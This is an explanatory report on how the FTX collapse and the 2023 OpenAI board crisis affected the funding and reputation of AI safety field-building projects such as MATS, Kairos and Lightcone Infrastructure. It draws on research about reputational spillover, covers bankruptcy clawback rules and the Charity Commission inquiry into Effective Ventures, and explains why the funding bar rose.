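# How scandals affect the reputation and funding of AI safety community projects

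## The funders, the projects and the label they share

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Much of its early money and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a philosophy and community that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. Effective altruism then went through two public crises. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's most prominent donors, later went to prison for fraud. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, and part of the press held effective altruism responsible. Fellowships, forums and event venues that had nothing to do with FTX or OpenAI's board drew on the same donors and often went by the same label in public.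 Critics also complain that AI safety is a closed circle that depends on a few people's money.

### What a community project is

An AI safety community project is a funded effort that builds the field rather than doing the research. Examples include fellowships, student groups, forums, shared offices and event venues.

MATS, an educational nonprofit, runs a research fellowship that mainly serves to train people. It offers fellows twelve weeks in Berkeley or London with mentors from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals and a computing budget (MATS, 2026). MATS estimates that each additional fellow costs about $40,800. It describes itself as well funded by Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

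Kairos works with people earlier in their careers. It supports AI safety groups at universities and runs SPAR, which matches beginners with research mentors. Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, and reported 6,000 applications to SPAR's latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos was founded in mid-2024, after both scandals.

Lightcone Infrastructure is harder to sort into one type. It runs LessWrong, an online forum where much discussion of AI risk takes place, and Lighthaven, an event venue in a former inn in Berkeley. It also ran shared offices in 2022 and early 2023, wrote much of the code behind the Effective Altruism Forum, and built the software another funder uses to allocate its grants. Despite this range of work, it is small. In *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), Lightcone Infrastructure asked for about $2 million to cover a year.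 The charity Effective Ventures ran Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a venue for workshops and meetings.

These projects depend unusually heavily on the goodwill of strangers. They all need donors. A fellowship also needs able people to apply, a student group needs its university to tolerate it, and a venue needs event organizers willing to put its name on their invitations.

### Where the money came from

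Open Philanthropy was by far the largest of those donors. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures supplied most of its money. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and reported that it had directed more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

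Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began in 2019. About 86 percent of the roughly $34 million the fund gave in 2025 went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, made much smaller grants, often to individuals who wanted a few months to retrain or to try out a research idea.

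The FTX Future Fund was the last of these funders to start, and it lasted nine months. Bankman-Fried's foundation launched it in February 2022 and planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By September it had awarded $160 million across all its causes, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022).

The LessWrong post *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates how much of each funder's money went to AI safety. It was last updated in January 2025, though some of the totals seem to stop at 2023.

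| Funder | Main source of its money | Estimated AI safety grants | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $336 million | from 2017 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $53 million | from 2019 |
| FTX Future Fund | Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX fortune | $32 million | February to August 2022 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | individual donors and Open Philanthropy | $10 million | from 2017 |

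On these figures, Open Philanthropy supplied a little under four-fifths of the four funders' combined total. Its true share is somewhat higher because about 40 percent of the LTFF's funding in 2022 came from it, so some of Open Philanthropy's dollars appear in the table twice. The estimates cover all of AI safety, including research, so they show who the main donors are but not how much each gave to community projects.

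The Future Fund's row understates how important it was at the time. It paid out its $32 million in about six months, while Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023. People had also begun to plan around what the Future Fund might give next. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, written in autumn 2023, estimated that the wider movement lost several hundred million dollars a year compared with what donors and grantees had expected before the collapse.

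The field has far more money now, and much of it still comes from the same source. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI grantmaking put its totals for technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion likely in 2026. The 2024 figure is well above outside estimates, probably because it includes more kinds of work. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, gives a higher 2025 total of $409 million, almost seven times that of the next largest funder on its list. Tallinn's fund is no longer a wholly separate source either, because Moskovitz joined its main 2026 round as a second donor and is paying for $29 million of the $63 million it recommended.

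The LTFF's managers closed it in August 2026, and a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, took over part of its role.

### How AI safety came to be associated with effective altruism

Effective altruism developed in the 2010s, in Oxford and Silicon Valley, as a different approach to charity. Its leaders urged people to choose causes by expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by the probability of achieving it. At first this favored work on global poverty and animal welfare. The same calculation can favor work to prevent a catastrophe that is unlikely but would kill everyone, and over time AI became a central concern. Some adherents also practiced "earning to give", taking a highly paid job to donate the income. Bankman-Fried told journalists that this idea was the only reason he had gone into finance.

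Practical ties, including common donors, connected AI safety to effective altruism more closely than shared concern alone would have. Moskovitz's money supported both AI safety groups and effective altruism groups. The Future Fund also supported both, awarding $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview, a philanthropic adviser that funds AI safety. Kahn noted that Longview's advisers included Nick Beckstead, the Future Fund's chief executive, and William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism and also advised the Future Fund.

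People moved between funders and grantees, and sometimes held posts at both. At one point the chairs of the LTFF and of its sister fund for effective altruism projects had also joined Open Philanthropy's staff. In a statement reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the two organizations acknowledged the overlap and promised to separate further. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) described similar ties for two OpenAI directors, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, and Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before she joined a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy funds. Both also sat on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. Semafor also described a network of nonprofits, conferences and online forums, built with money from donors such as Moskovitz, in which the same people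 could meet several times a year.

Fiscal sponsorship legally linked projects that otherwise had only social ties. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that takes on a project as part of its own legal entity, receives the project's donations and answers to the regulator for it. Effective Ventures did this for the Centre for Effective Altruism and a number of other projects, and its British charity was itself once called the Centre for Effective Altruism. A regulator's inquiry into the sponsor was therefore an inquiry into the entity legally responsible for every sponsored project, whatever work the project did.

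How much any of this justified the label is debatable. In September 2023 OpenAI told a journalist that none of its board members were effective altruists. Two months later Semafor counted three of the six as having deep ties to the movement. McCauley's tie was clear enough. The third director on the list was Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. He was included because he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, and voiced similar worries about AI. If the label is broad enough to cover both McCauley and D'Angelo, it can cover almost anyone who works in AI safety.

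### The main dates

Most of the dates for Effective Ventures come from Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026).

- **April 2022:** Effective Ventures buys Wytham Abbey with money from Open Philanthropy.
- **November 2022:** FTX files for bankruptcy, and the FTX Future Fund shuts down.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman as chief executive.
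- **November 2023:** Effective Ventures announces that its projects will become independent entities.
- **March 2024:** A US court sentences Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.
- **May 2024:** The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, ends its inquiry into Effective Ventures.
- **November 2025:** Effective Ventures completes the sale of Wytham Abbey for £5.95 million.

### Spillover, funding shock and a project's own conduct

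A reputational spillover is a change in how people treat one organization that is caused by another organization's conduct. After Altman's dismissal, Tallinn told Semafor that the affair showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", a conclusion about a whole class of companies based on the behavior of one board. If he had then declined to back a different company because it had a similar scheme, that company would have suffered a spillover. The definition is based on treatment because people often voice a lower opinion of an organization but keep giving, applying and attending as before. A remark to a reporter is therefore weaker evidence of a spillover than a withheld investment.

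A funding shock is a loss of money after a scandal, and it would hurt a project even if nobody thought worse of the project. For example, ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, had received the first part of a $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family foundation when FTX failed. The foundation then put the payments due in 2023 and 2024 on hold.

The Centre for Effective Altruism had drawn this distinction before FTX fell. Kahn found that the Centre's filings with the Charity Commission listed "loss of major donors" and "Major PR/reputation loss" as separate risks. FTX's collapse brought both at once. If Bankman-Fried had lost his fortune honestly, in an ordinary market crash, the grants would still have vanished, so that part of the damage is a funding shock. Any further harm from the fraud, and from his closeness to the movement, is reputational. The two are easier to separate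 in the OpenAI crisis, which bankrupted none of the field's donors.

A project can also lose support because of its own conduct rather than through spillover. In October 2026, SFF withdrew its recommendation of a grant to one researcher because of his public statements, which the fund called contrary to its values.

Real cases mix the three. The Charity Commission opened its inquiry into Effective Ventures after a funder's bankruptcy, but found weaknesses in the charity's own governance, which the trustees had taken steps to correct. The British charity's income fell from £31.7 million to £12.1 million in the year to June 2025, but the accounts don't show how much of the drop, if any, was due to lasting damage to its reputation. By then the charity was moving its projects into independent organizations, and those projects presumably took their donations with them.

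Two questions follow. The first, a factual one, is whether the scandals harmed AI safety projects that had no part in them, beyond the loss of FTX's money.

The second question is whether funders should count reputational risks against a grant, and if so, how heavily. A grant can make a scandal more likely, or link more projects together, so that more of them suffer if one happens. Some of that harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the funder and the grantee. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of the fund's managers wrote that some of the grants he had been most excited about created reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism and for effective altruism generally, and that the Centre's constraints had come to shape what he would consider. He thought the Centre's caution reasonable but did not want to keep working under it.

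## How a scandal at one organization harms others

A reputational spillover of the kind the LTFF manager worried about takes four steps.

1. Someone whose support matters, such as a donor, an applicant or an official, hears about the event.
2. That person places the offender in a category.
3. The person comes to think worse of the whole category.
4. The person acts on the new opinion by withholding money, an application, a partnership or a permit.

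A donor to an AI safety fellowship who read about FTX in November 2022 might have sold her bitcoin but renewed her gift if she thought of Sam Bankman-Fried as a cryptocurrency trader. If she thought of him as an effective altruist, and knew that the fellowship's founders were too, she might have decided that effective altruists were reckless with money and stopped giving. She might have kept giving anyway if she had known the founders well and seen their accounts.

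The main research on these steps covers chemical companies, mutual funds, scientific papers and aid charities. It is more useful for identifying which ties spread harm than for estimating how much harm an AI safety project should expect, because there is no fixed rate for converting a fall in share price or citations into a fall in grants or applications.

### Hearing of the event and choosing a category

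In the early 2000s the Swedish press reported a series of scandals at the insurance company Skandia. In one, relatives of its top managers had obtained rental apartments very cheaply. The separate company that managed Skandia's mutual funds had done nothing wrong. In their 2009 paper *Undeserved Loss*, Stefan Jonsson, Henrich Greve and Takako Fujiwara-Greve studied how the fund company's customers reacted. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, customers withdrew money from Skandia's funds and also from funds owned by other, innocent insurers. They had apparently grouped the funds by type of owner, which is a poor guide to how a fund company treats its clients.

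Greve wrote that each press mention of the scandal led customers to withdraw more money, and that Skandia took three years to recover. He could not tell whether repeated coverage reached new people or made those who already knew less patient.

The harm from a scandal can also be limited mostly to similar organizations. In February 2018 a scandal broke over sexual exploitation in Haiti by staff of Oxfam Great Britain, a large aid charity. Sight Magazine reported that in a later survey of 1,000 people by the consultancy nfpSynergy, 54 percent had "a great deal" or "quite a lot of" confidence in charities, down from 60 percent the previous November. nfpSynergy concluded that the scandal mainly harmed aid and development agencies, which people already trusted less, and did not harm other kinds of charity.

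Even the six points may overstate the effect on charities in general. Garton (2018) pointed out in *What is leading to a decline in trust in charities?* that trust was falling before the Oxfam story appeared. The number of Britons who gave to charity had also fallen for three years in a row, according to The Week's *Donations fall as scandal-hit charities lose public trust*.

Oxfam's Haiti scandal seems to have had little effect on Australians' trust in aid charities. Wood (2018), in *Has the Haiti scandal caused a collapse in trust in Australian NGOs?*, compared a survey of more than 1,000 Australians in late 2017 with one of 500 in March 2018, just after the height of the scandal. Both asked how far people trusted Australian aid charities to do the right thing, on a scale from zero to ten. The average fell by a fifth of a point, which was not statistically significant. Wood suspected that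 some respondents might not connect Oxfam with Australian charities, so he asked another 500 people a version of the question that named Oxfam as an example. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the first 500.

That rules out one explanation, but naming Oxfam would make no difference to someone who had never heard of the scandal. Low awareness or settled opinions could each explain Wood's result. The result was also not entirely null, since answers to the version that named Oxfam differed significantly from the 2017 answers. Wood found this comparison hard to interpret because both the wording and the date had changed.

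### Thinking worse of the whole category

It is reasonable to judge people by their group when you can't judge them individually. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* summarizes a theory of collective reputation that the economist Jean Tirole built on this point in 1996. Outsiders have limited information about each member's conduct, so they also rely on the group's past record. Newcomers can then suffer for an "original sin of their elders" long after the elders have gone. On this theory, Kairos, which started in mid-2024, could suffer for what happened in 2022.

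Only some events justify a change of opinion about the whole group. Scientific retractions are a good way to compare both kinds of event, because journals retract papers for reasons ranging from fraud to printing errors. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) examined more than 1,100 retractions in biomedicine. They used the keywords that professional indexers assign to each paper to find about 60,000 closely related articles published before the retraction. They compared citations to these articles with citations to 110,000 others from the same journals and years.

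The retracted papers lost 69 percent of their citations relative to similar papers. The related articles, whose authors had done nothing wrong, lost about 6 percent, and this loss grew over the following years. That is a small loss for one article, but each retracted paper had about 60 related articles, and the researchers estimated that the average field lost 75 citations in total.

When a retraction cast no doubt on the findings, for example because a publisher had printed a paper twice, related articles lost nothing. When the findings were invalid, related articles lost much more after fraud or misconduct than after an honest mistake. A scientist who cared only about which results to trust would have little reason to react differently, since the findings were invalid in both cases. Azoulay and colleagues therefore suspect that some scientists avoided the field to protect their own standing.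 They also found that scientists in industry, who presumably worry less about academic status, reacted much less than academics. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2012) acknowledged that scientists might also have learned that the field's foundations were weak.

Fraud does even more harm when the offender is famous. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger found that eminent scientists were penalized more harshly than less distinguished peers after a retraction, but only in cases of fraud or misconduct. The FTX scandal involved both fraud and a celebrated donor. The OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive was closer to a disputed judgment, so on this evidence it should reflect less badly on people who had no part in it.

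People also seem to judge an organization more harshly after a scandal if it makes high moral claims. *The moral disillusionment model of organisational transgressions* (Hornsey, Mangan et al., 2020) found that consumers react more negatively to an ethical lapse by a nonprofit than by other organizations. A movement that presents itself as the most effective way to do good invites the same reaction.

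Unfamiliarity also helps a scandal harm other organizations. Barnett and King cite an argument by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Elke Weber that a train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because people understand trains. A small accident at a genetics laboratory can frighten the public far more if people take it as a warning of worse to come. Few outsiders know what an AI safety organization does, so they have little to weigh against one bad example. Distrust can also spread without people thinking much about categories. In experiments by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, brief exposure to the idea that people often cheat at a game made participants trust other players less, though it did not make them cheat.

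### Acting on the new opinion

Leaving a job or giving up a fellowship is much harder than moving money out of a mutual fund, so people may keep working for an organization they have come to distrust. Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues (2023) systematically review research on charity scandals in *Nonprofit Scandals*, but most of that research concerns donors. A research note from ERNOP (2026), a network of philanthropy researchers, summarizes a study of volunteers, which found that a scandal's moral intensity (roughly, how grave the wrong seems) affected their willingness to donate but had no significant effect on whether they volunteered. The study concerned nonprofits in general and did not test whether the harm spread to nonprofits that were not involved. If the pattern also holds for AI safety projects and their staff, donors will probably leave before staff do.

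Institutions can skip the third step. An insurer or a regulator may treat every member of a category alike because a single rule is cheaper, or because it can't tell good members from bad. Barnett and King note that the US government charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps because it could not establish which companies had filled them. A university could likewise refuse rooms to every student group with a certain word in its name without holding any opinion about the students.

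Journalists and officials also look harder at similar organizations after a scandal, and sometimes they find real faults. Clarke's *The Credibility of International Non-Governmental Organizations and the Oxfam Scandal of 2018* describes a crisis that spread quickly from Oxfam to other international charities and badly damaged their reputations. But Prospect notes that later stories directly implicated some of those charities, including Save the Children and Médecins Sans Frontières, so part of the harm came from their own conduct.

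### Reputation as a shared resource

In 2002 Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett described an industry's reputation as a commons, like a shared fishery. A "reputation commons" exists whenever one company's conduct changes how people judge another. As with overfishing, the incentives are bad, because a company that cuts corners keeps all the savings while its competitors bear part of the damage if something goes wrong. The National Academies give the example of the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill, which damaged Exxon's reputation and lowered public opinion of the whole oil industry.

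Barnett and King tested the idea on American chemical companies. They collected 92 industrial accidents from 1980 to 2000 that had injured or killed someone. For the five days after each accident, they compared the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations to the prices expected from the wider market's movements. The companies responsible for the accidents lost about 1 percent of their value on average.

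Before December 1984, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. That month, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 3,000 people. Over the next five years, the average drop for these other companies was about 1.1 percent, roughly what the companies that had the accidents lost over the whole study period. The 92 accidents studied do not include Bhopal, so its own effect on share prices does not inflate the figure. The leak seems to have made investors more sensitive to later, smaller accidents. The size of the change is uncertain because only about 4 percent of the observations date from before Bhopal.

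From 1990 the spillover was negligible. By then the industry's trade association had launched Responsible Care, a program that required companies to open their plants to visitors and talk to local officials about risks. An accident at a member company now did less harm to the rest of the industry, even though earlier studies had found that members did not cut pollution any faster than other companies.

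Membership gave a company no extra protection from accidents elsewhere. Each member in effect took on the burdens of membership to protect other companies from its own mistakes. Other changes around 1990 could explain part of the overall drop, but they don't easily explain why accidents at member companies in particular became less harmful to others.

### When others gain

People who leave an organization after a scandal often still want what it offered, and they may go to a competitor. The retraction study found a general loss, but older papers that the retracted article had cited received about 6 percent more citations after the retraction, probably because researchers who stayed in the field went back to work they could still trust.

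An organization does not necessarily gain from a competitor's scandal. Barnett and King describe a 1985 study by Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman in which one drug company's recall lowered the combined share price of 50 rivals by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. Investors evidently expected the damage to the industry, whether from nervous buyers or stricter regulators, to outweigh any sales General Motors might gain.

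An organization not involved in a scandal will probably gain from it when people still want what the organization provides, blame only the offender, and can see that the organization is different. The difference also has to be hard to fake. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had no outside auditor to confirm that members followed the rules, which may be why membership gave companies no extra protection. Similarly, an AI safety group can claim on its website to be independent of effective altruism without having to prove it. Separate founders, donors and premises are harder to imitate, and a group that has them could attract donors who still worry about AI but no longer trust the organizations they used to fund.

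### Predictions for AI safety projects

Sharing a label with an organization in a scandal should do the most damage among people who know little else about a project. Projects with "effective altruism" in their names were therefore the most exposed to the FTX scandal, if people saw it as an effective altruism scandal. Anyone who saw it as a cryptocurrency scandal had no reason to think worse of an AI safety fellowship. People could not treat the OpenAI crisis as similarly unrelated to AI safety, because it was a dispute over how to govern an AI company.

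Apart from the lost funding, sharing a funder should matter less. Most applicants to a fellowship probably don't know who pays for it, and a donor has less control over a grantee than an owner has over a subsidiary. Fiscal sponsorship is closer to the Skandia case, so projects that were legally part of Effective Ventures should have suffered more than independent projects that had only accepted a grant from the same donor.

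Organizations that share staff remain linked even if one changes its name, and lesser-known staff are most at risk from the association. In *Does Science Self-Correct?*, Clancy describes a 2019 study by Jin, Jones, Lu and Uzzi of scientists whose co-authored papers were retracted. The most eminent tenth lost hardly any citations to their other work, while the rest lost significantly more. By analogy, association with the FTX Future Fund should have done more lasting harm to the reputation of a junior researcher who had worked there than to that of a well-known professor who had advised it. Projects that depended directly on the organization at fault should also suffer more, since articles that built on a retracted paper lost about 15 percent of their citations, well above the average loss for the field.

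People are likely to react most strongly to a scandal if they don't know the projects well and their own reputations depend on whom they associate with. Both are often true of civil servants, politicians and university administrators. Applicants have more reason to look past a scandal. Someone who applies to MATS could get a stipend and a mentor, and can ask former fellows what the program is like. Large specialist funders are harder to predict. They know their grantees well enough to distinguish them from the organization at fault, but their own reputations also depend on everything they fund.

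Barnett and King's results suggest that the Bhopal disaster made investors react more strongly to later, much smaller accidents. The collapse of FTX may also have made people react more strongly to later scandals linked to effective altruism. If so, the OpenAI crisis a year later did more harm to other organizations than it would have done had FTX not collapsed.

Comparing projects can test some of this. If the label caused harm, projects that carried it should have lost more applicants and donors than similar projects that had the same funders but not the label. Equal losses in both groups would suggest a common cause, such as the loss of FTX's money.

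## The FTX collapse: lost grants, repayment claims and a higher funding bar

FTX's collapse cut off funding before most people had time to change their minds about anyone who had received it. The exchange filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. The people who ran its Future Fund resigned together that week, and Kahn reported that they expected the fund to be unable to honor many of its grants. Some grantees never received money they had planned around, while others risked having to return money they already had. The collapse also affected projects that had never applied to the Future Fund, because more applicants were now competing for the remaining donors' money.

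### What the Future Fund had awarded

Published totals for the fund range from $132 million to $210 million, partly because they come from different dates. In a June update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million across all its causes, with about $25 million more likely to follow soon. The sum is close to the $160 million that Kahn gives for awards up to September 1. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) attributes the $160 million to the fund's staff alone and adds $50 million that outside advisers had promised. Because this source is only a brief item on a cryptocurrency news site, $160 million is the safer figure, but it may be too low.

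The fund listed 76 of its 262 awards under artificial intelligence, and those 76 were worth $20 million. The outside estimate of $32 million for AI safety covers awards up to August rather than June, and may include some that the fund listed under other headings, such as effective altruism ($34 million). These figures don't show how much money had reached grantees by November.

People outside the fund's staff, called "regrantors", had chosen 60 of the 76 AI awards. The fund gave each of its more than 100 regrantors a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and usually approved their proposals within 72 hours. One regrant of $5 million went to Ought, which was building a research assistant called Elicit. Another, of up to $490,000, went to ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer course for up to 100 students. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000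 each for a summer of research or study, mainly in AI safety.

The fund liked regranting because it turned up projects that its own staff would not have heard of. This became a weakness after the collapse, because other funders probably hadn't heard of many of these projects either and would have had to assess them from the beginning.

A grantee still waiting for payment could file a claim in the bankruptcy if its agreement was legally binding, then wait, perhaps for years, with FTX's other creditors. Otherwise it needed a new donor. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees hurt by the collapse, including those in AI safety, but did not commit to honoring the Future Fund's promises. Longterm Wiki's summary indicates that Open Philanthropy applied its usual test of cost-effectiveness to these applications.

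Our World in Data, a research publisher, avoided these problems. Kahn found that its trustees had turned down $7.5 million from the Future Fund after vetting the donor.

### How a clawback works

When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining assets form an estate, which is used to repay the people the company owes. A clawback is a legal demand, made on the estate's behalf, for the return of money the company paid out before it collapsed.

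The main rules are in the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, which lets an estate cancel certain payments made in the two years before the filing. For FTX, that period began in November 2020, before the Future Fund existed, so every grant the fund made fell within it.

The estate must then show either that the company made the payment to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or that the company received much less than the payment was worth and was insolvent at the time or became insolvent as a result. The second ground does not require anyone to have acted dishonestly.

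Gifts are especially vulnerable on the second ground. Good faith protects a recipient only to the extent that it gave value to the bankrupt company, and the law defines value as property or the settlement of a debt. If FTX had paid a caterer $100,000 for food at the market price, the caterer could keep the money as long as it acted in good faith. Suppose FTX had instead given a charity $100,000 for a course on AI safety. The students might have learned a great deal, but FTX would have received nothing it could sell to repay its customers, so the charity could owe the full $100,000 even after spending it all as promised.

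American law protects some charitable gifts from claims on the second ground. A gift can qualify if it was no more than 15 percent of the donor's gross income for the year, or if it was in line with the donor's past giving. But the donor has to be a "natural person", so the exemption does not cover gifts from a company or its foundation.

A separate rule covers payments made in the last 90 days before a filing (for FTX, from mid-August 2022), or in the last year if the recipient was an insider. The Department of Justice's *Avoidance Powers*, from an archived legal manual, explains that this rule exists to treat creditors equally rather than to punish wrongdoing. If an insolvent company repays one creditor in full just before it fails, less remains for the others. The estate can take the payment back if it left that creditor better off than a liquidation would have, even if the creditor knew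 nothing of the company's troubles. For a grantee, the rule would matter mainly if FTX had already owed it the money, for example as the second installment of a binding agreement.

The U.S. Code generally gives bankruptcy estates two years from the start of the case to sue. In *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired*, Molly (2025) concluded that the deadline for suing FTX's grantees passed in November 2024. Molly, who was Open Philanthropy's managing counsel when FTX failed, added that a demand letter alone did not extend the deadline. Grantees abroad could still be sued under local law, which in New Zealand can allow six years.

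Until then, a careful grantee had reason to keep money in reserve instead of spending it on its work. Even a small grant might have to be repaid because, as Molly noted in another post, the estate had a second law firm working on small claims. In one court filing, however, the estate's lawyers wrote that suing many of the smaller organizations and people who had received FTX money through another charity would cost more than it was worth.

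### Who paid the money back

That filing concerned Effective Ventures' American charity. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported that FTX had asked a Delaware judge in November 2023 to approve a settlement in which the charity would pay more than $22.5 million. The British charity returned another $4.2 million. In December 2023, Effective Ventures announced that the two charities had paid $26,786,503 in total, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

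Effective Ventures did not explain why it agreed to return the full amount. When Habryka, the head of Lightcone Infrastructure, posted about the American filing on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter suggested some reasons. The commenter thought the most likely reason was that the charity had no workable defense for the 2022 money. In exchange for repayment, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019, which would have been harder to win. The commenter also thought it plausible that the charity expected to save money by fighting the claim but feared how that would look. If so, part of the settlement was a payment to protect its reputation.

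According to the same discussion, most of the American charity's FTX money was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview. About $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, a program for talented high school students, and about $750,000 was for the LTFF. These projects did different work but faced one legal claim because their money came through the same charity.

The settlement may not have left each of them short of money. Effective Ventures said that all the money came either from FTX or from donors who supported using it this way. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost. If he was right, money from the field's largest funder went to FTX's creditors instead of to new projects.

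Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders had to take that conclusion largely on trust.

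The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems under human control, decided in 2022 to return its $1.25 million grant. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, even if the law did not require ARC to return it. ARC acknowledged that the decision was easy because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Returning a grant would have been much harder for a project that had already spent it on salaries and had no other donor.

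Even so, ARC had to set the money aside until it was clear how to return it responsibly. It sent the grant back in 2024, minus its legal and administrative expenses.

The estate also made a claim against Lightcone Infrastructure, but its claims were not limited to organizations close to effective altruism. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford University, where Bankman-Fried's parents had both taught at the law school, would return its FTX gifts. A lawsuit put the gifts at about $5.5 million, and Stanford said they were largely for pandemic prevention and research. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024) describes a settlement with the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The estate evidently sought repayment from whoever had received money, so an AI safety project that had to repay a grant did not necessarily have to do so because of its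 association with effective altruism.

### The Charity Commission's inquiry

Effective Ventures' British charity reported itself to the regulator eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The charity held £3.3 million plus $300,000 from FTX and related organizations. One of its trustees was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund. In early December, the charity told the regulator that it had excluded both trustees from decisions about the bankruptcy.

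The Charity Commission opened a formal inquiry on December 19, 2022, according to its official report, *Charity Inquiry* (2024). The Commission examined whether the trustees were protecting the charity's assets, and how they ran the charity and handled conflicts of interest. The public learned of the inquiry six weeks later from a Commission press release, *Regulator investigates charity linked to failed cryptocurrency platform*. The release reported no indication of wrongdoing by the trustees, but the headline left that out.

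The Charity Commission found no fault with how the trustees handled the FTX funds. They had acted quickly after the collapse, kept the funds separate, and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency under money laundering law. They had also taken independent legal advice before agreeing to repay the estate.

The Commission found weaknesses in the charity's governance. Because two trustees had ties to FTX, it was not always clear whether they were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before the collapse. The charity had no dedicated finance team until 2022, and it had not followed or regularly reviewed its financial policies as its income grew. However, the Commission found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests, or that conflicts over FTX's money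 had gone unmanaged.

The inquiry also covered a matter unrelated to FTX. In February 2023 the trustees reported a safeguarding incident that had happened before the trustee involved joined the board. The charity investigated and found no wider pattern, and the trustee resigned. The Commission advised the charity to strengthen its policies further.

The Charity Commission's inquiry into Effective Ventures ended on May 22, 2024, after 17 months, without a finding of misconduct in the handling of FTX's money. The commission's head of investigations said it had wanted to ensure that the charity was protected from "financial or reputational damage". But an inquiry can itself damage a charity's reputation, especially among people who hear that it has opened and never learn how it ended.

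### Why the funding bar rose for everyone

Open Philanthropy had no money invested in FTX, but it paused most new longtermist grants within days of the collapse. These grants were meant to improve the long-run future and covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, expected the pause to last about a month. In the meantime, Open Philanthropy would honor its existing commitments, prevent serious disruption to its core grantees' work, and still make some urgent grants, particularly small ones that seemed very likely to meet its new funding standard.

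Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy's funding bar, the minimum expected good per dollar at which it would make a grant, would have to rise, though he did not yet know by how much. Open Philanthropy had no precise formula for the bar, only guidance to its staff on which requests to fund generously, consider carefully or reject.

A simple example shows why the funding bar had to rise. Two funders have $40 million each, and ten projects cost $10 million each. The best project would do 20 units of good, and each one after it would do 2 fewer, down to 2 for the tenth. Together the funders can pay for eight projects, the weakest of which does 6 units. If one funder disappears, the other can afford only four, the weakest of which does 14. The bar has more than doubled, although the surviving funder has as much money as before and thinks no worse of any project.

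Four projects have now lost their grants, and some of them may never have received any money from the funder that failed. The surviving funder might drop a project it had always supported because a better one now needs the money. In total, the projects do about a third less good than before. The loss is less than half because the least effective projects lose their grants first.

How far the funding bar rises depends on how quickly the good projects run out. If total good grows with the logarithm of spending, halving the money doubles the bar. If equally good projects never ran out, the bar would stay the same, but half of the projects that would have received grants would get nothing.

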